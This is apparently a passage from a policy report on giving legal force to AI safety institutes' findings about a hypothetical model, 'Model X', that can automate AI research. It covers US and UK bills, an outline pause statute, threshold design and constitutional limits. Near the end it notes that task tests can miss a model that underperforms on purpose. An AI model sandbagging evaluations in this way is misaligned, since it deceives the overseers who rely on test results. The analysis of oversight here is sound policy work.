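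Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so the next versions may be stronger. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. It would be the first of these American proposals to directly address the ability described in the Model X finding.

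Congress often attaches unrelated measures to the annual defence authorisation bill because it nearly always passes. In November, leaders of both parties in the House supported using it for export controls on AI chips. The four bills that Lau and colleagues list as possible sources of text all concern those controls and would not give CAISI's findings legal effect, although negotiators could have added other provisions in December.

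### British proposals

The British proposals are less detailed. The Commons business committee's *Guardrails for growth* proposes a separate regulator. AISI's finding about Model X would have an effect only if that regulator acted on it. The government's reply is due in January 2027.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called in September 2026 for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The legal effect of AISI's findings would depend on whether that regulator absorbed AISI or received its reports. In December, the government's main legislative plan for AI security was still its amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

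The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on Friday 13 November. Parliament usually reserves Fridays for bills from individual members. Few of those become law without government support, and the government had already rejected a kill switch.

Any law against superintelligence would also need someone to decide whether a particular system qualified. If the law left that decision to AISI, its finding could make a release illegal at once. If the law created only a criminal offence, AISI's finding would be evidence for the prosecution, and a jury could reject it.

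### Four positions on the institutes' role

Supporters of the present arrangement value its flexibility. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that companies are usually eager to adopt NIST's guidance, which NIST develops with them and keeps revising. Mandatory rules would be harder to correct when the technology changes.

Others want to put the institutes into law but leave cooperation voluntary. In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, chairman Brian Babin presented H.R. 9363 as strengthening "voluntary collaboration between government and industry". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research group, told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do roughly its current work "maybe a little bit better". Stability could also help it recruit.

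The business committee and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would both keep fact-finding separate from decisions. Under the bill, private verifiers would be the main fact-finders. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill because verifiers can update their methods without waiting for Congress. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the verifier model, also supports it but wants the government to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent (Fathom 2026).

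Few people have proposed giving the institutes themselves the power to stop a release. Lord Tarassenko's amendments in the Lords were linked to statutory powers for AISI, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make one department responsible for both testing and enforcement. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports that Cantwell insists federal agencies must lead the testing of frontier models, but agencies could do that and leave the release decision to someone else.

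| Arrangement | Candour from developers | Speed | Independence from ministers | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary institute | Good while findings cost little | Fast, if ministers allow publication | Weak | Nobody has to answer for ignoring a finding |
| Statutory institute without powers | Similar, with legal protection for secrets | Fast | Stronger, if the law protects the director | Reports to the legislature |
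| Institute finds facts, regulator decides | Lower, unless the law compels access | Slower, because two bodies must act | Depends on both bodies | Developer can challenge the regulator |
| Institute decides | Lowest without compulsory access | One decision, but more procedure | Needs the most protection | Strong only with a full appeal |

### Whether the tester should also decide

Aviation offers the best evidence that people speak more openly when the body collecting reports is separate from the regulator. In 1975, the US Federal Aviation Administration invited pilots and controllers to report safety problems, but many feared it would use the reports to punish them. NASA took over the scheme the next year. It removes identifying details before sharing reports, and has received more than a million.

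The NASA comparison gives the business committee's plan only limited support. NASA encourages candour partly by keeping the source of a report from the regulator, whereas AISI would have to name Model X and its developer for the regulator to act. A developer that expected AISI to send its results straight to an enforcement body would have almost as much reason to withhold information as if AISI were that body. Separating the two could still protect some information if a statute sent test results to the regulator but kept staff interviews and trade secrets inside AISI. The statute would also have to require developers to give AISI access, because those with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer it.

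The history of drug regulation supports combining the two roles. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, received an application to sell the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly asked the manufacturer for better safety evidence, and the drug never went on general sale in the United States. In Europe and elsewhere, it caused thousands of birth defects. Kelsey could withhold approval because the evidence of safety was poor, without having to prove that the drug was dangerous. An institute with similar power could hold back Model X until the developer had explained how it would control the model. Without that power, the institute could only report that the evidence was thin and leave a regulator to decide whether to act.

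But a body that can block a release also has a reason to be too cautious. The public would blame it for a disaster that followed an approval, and few people would notice the benefits it had delayed. Separating testing from the decision to block a release makes that bias easier to see, because the institute publishes the facts before anyone decides how much risk to accept. This is especially useful for AI research automation, where the test results are uncertain. The acceptable level of risk there is a political question, so an elected minister or a regulator that answers to Parliament should set the threshold.

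Separation alone does not make an institute independent. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces official economic forecasts, has no power to change a budget, but Parliament gave it complete discretion over how it does its work. The chancellor needs the consent of a Commons committee to dismiss its leaders. Ministers can disagree with its forecasts but have promised to tell Parliament why. A similar law for AISI would make it hard for ministers to suppress or ignore a finding about Model X, even if the law placed no duty on the developer.

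The main weakness of separating the finding from the decision is the delay between them. If AISI announced its finding on Monday and the regulator needed a month to consider it, the developer could release Model X that Friday. A statute could solve this by having the finding trigger a short, automatic pause and leaving any longer restriction to the regulator.

### An outline statute for Model X

A law along these lines would make the institute's finding binding for a few weeks. It would need at least the following parts.

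| Part | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers above a set level of AI spending, including models that they use only internally |
| Access | Developers must provide the model, a version with reduced safeguards, and records of research done by AI |
| Threshold | The regulator defines it in published rules and reviews it every six months |
| Draft finding | The institute sends the developer its evidence and allows five working days for a reply |
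| Finding | The institute publishes its results, the uncertainty and the models covered |
| Pause | The developer may not release the model or expand its internal use until 30 days after the finding |
| Decision | The regulator ends the pause, extends it or sets conditions, and the pause lapses if it does nothing |
| Appeal | A court can suspend the pause at once and review the regulator's decision |

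The pause would have to begin when the developer received the draft. Otherwise, a developer that received the draft on Monday could release Model X on Friday, before its five days to reply had ended. Starting the pause then would give the draft legal force, so a senior official would need to approve the draft, and the pause would need to end if no finding followed within, say, two weeks.

This law would answer Fathom's criticism because, unlike section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, it would not require proof of imminent catastrophe. But it would sometimes delay a harmless model. In a market where companies release new models every few months, a pause of at most about six weeks would be a real but bearable burden for the developer. If the regulator could renew the pause without making a new decision and giving reasons, the pause could become a ban.

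The law would also have to specify who may use the institute's results. If the regulator could not use them, as H.R. 9363 might provide, the scheme would fail. A workable compromise would let the regulator use test results to make decisions about the model but not to punish the developer for disclosing a problem. Victims of an accident should still be able to use a published finding in court, because they were not part of the bargain between the developer and the government.

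### Defining AI research automation

The threshold would be the hardest part to write, because "automating AI research" can mean three different things, and developers hold most of the evidence on two of them.

The share of research that AI does inside a company is the most direct measure, but it depends on the company's own definitions. For its figure of 26%, Anthropic chose what counted as a research task and when Claude had done most of the work. If a legal duty began at 50%, a developer could stay below it by splitting tasks differently or asking staff to approve each step. An institute would therefore need the underlying records and the right to classify the tasks itself.

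The pace of progress is closer to what officials fear, because safety work could fall behind if progress accelerates. But the pace is difficult to measure, and the causes of a change in pace are harder to identify. METR's estimate of how much AI contributed to Anthropic's speed-up was very uncertain, and more computing power or a good idea can also speed up progress. A court would struggle to uphold a ban that depended on separating these causes.

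An institute can run a task test itself. The statute could define the threshold as an AI system's success in at least half of a set of week-long AI research projects, with no human help after the initial instructions. The institute would keep the projects secret, measure how long skilled people take to complete a sample of them, and publish examples of the kind of work involved.

Even then, the number of attempts matters. Suppose Model X succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts. If its true success rate were 50%, it would do at least that well about 6% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. Requiring 15 successes would reduce that chance to about 2%, but a model with a true success rate of 70% would then fall short of that threshold more than half the time. More attempts would reduce both errors, but week-long projects are expensive to create and slow to run. The legislature or regulator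 should therefore decide which error is worse, so that the institute does not have to make that choice while testing a particular model.

Task tests can also miss a model that does badly on purpose, or one that becomes capable only with the developer's private research tools, so they are better suited to being the legal trigger than the only evidence. The law could require developers to report their internal research figures every month, with penalties for false reports, and the institute could treat a sudden rise in those figures as a reason to test. Trahan's proposed audits of recursive self-improvement could provide some of this information.

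### Constitutional limits on American statutes

Congress can let an agency set the threshold if the statute gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court applied that fairly generous test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it upheld a scheme that lets a federal agency set charges to subsidise telephone and internet services. An instruction to identify models that can automate AI research and thereby create a serious risk of losing control would probably be enough, though one to stop "dangerous AI" would be more vulnerable to challenge.

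Congress has less freedom to give binding power to private organisations than to federal agencies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Private bodies can advise and assist if an agency keeps the final decision. The FRONTIER Act fits this rule because its verifiers refer a dangerous model to the commerce secretary. A law under which a verifier's finding automatically stopped a release would be much more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A law that gave AISI's findings automatic force in the United States would raise similar objections.

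CAISI would also need a superior who could overrule it. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a Senate-confirmed official must be able to review the decisions of patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary. A CAISI director appointed by the secretary could probably issue a short pause if the secretary could lift it. That would weaken the center's independence, since a secretary who wanted a model on the market could lift the pause the day it began. Congress could require the secretary to publish the reasons for lifting a pause.

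Courts would examine the definition more closely than they once did. For 40 years, under *Chevron* (1984), they accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

If Congress wrote only "able to automate AI research", the developer of Model X could argue that the phrase means replacing whole research teams, and the judge could agree even if CAISI's reading was also reasonable. Congress could avoid much of this dispute by expressly authorising the under secretary to define the term by regulation, which *Loper Bright* still allows within limits. Because the ruling concerned law rather than facts, judges would continue to give CAISI's technical conclusions considerable weight. The developer would therefore have a better chance of persuading a court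 that CAISI had used the wrong test than that it had misread the results.

The FRONTIER Act would require the under secretary to write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and the under secretary might try to make every framework treat a CAISI finding as decisive. But the bill describes the frameworks' thresholds as those "utilized by such developer", so a court could conclude that each company sets its own thresholds.

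The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the under secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build Model X with fewer operations than that, the law would not cover it until Congress lowered the threshold.
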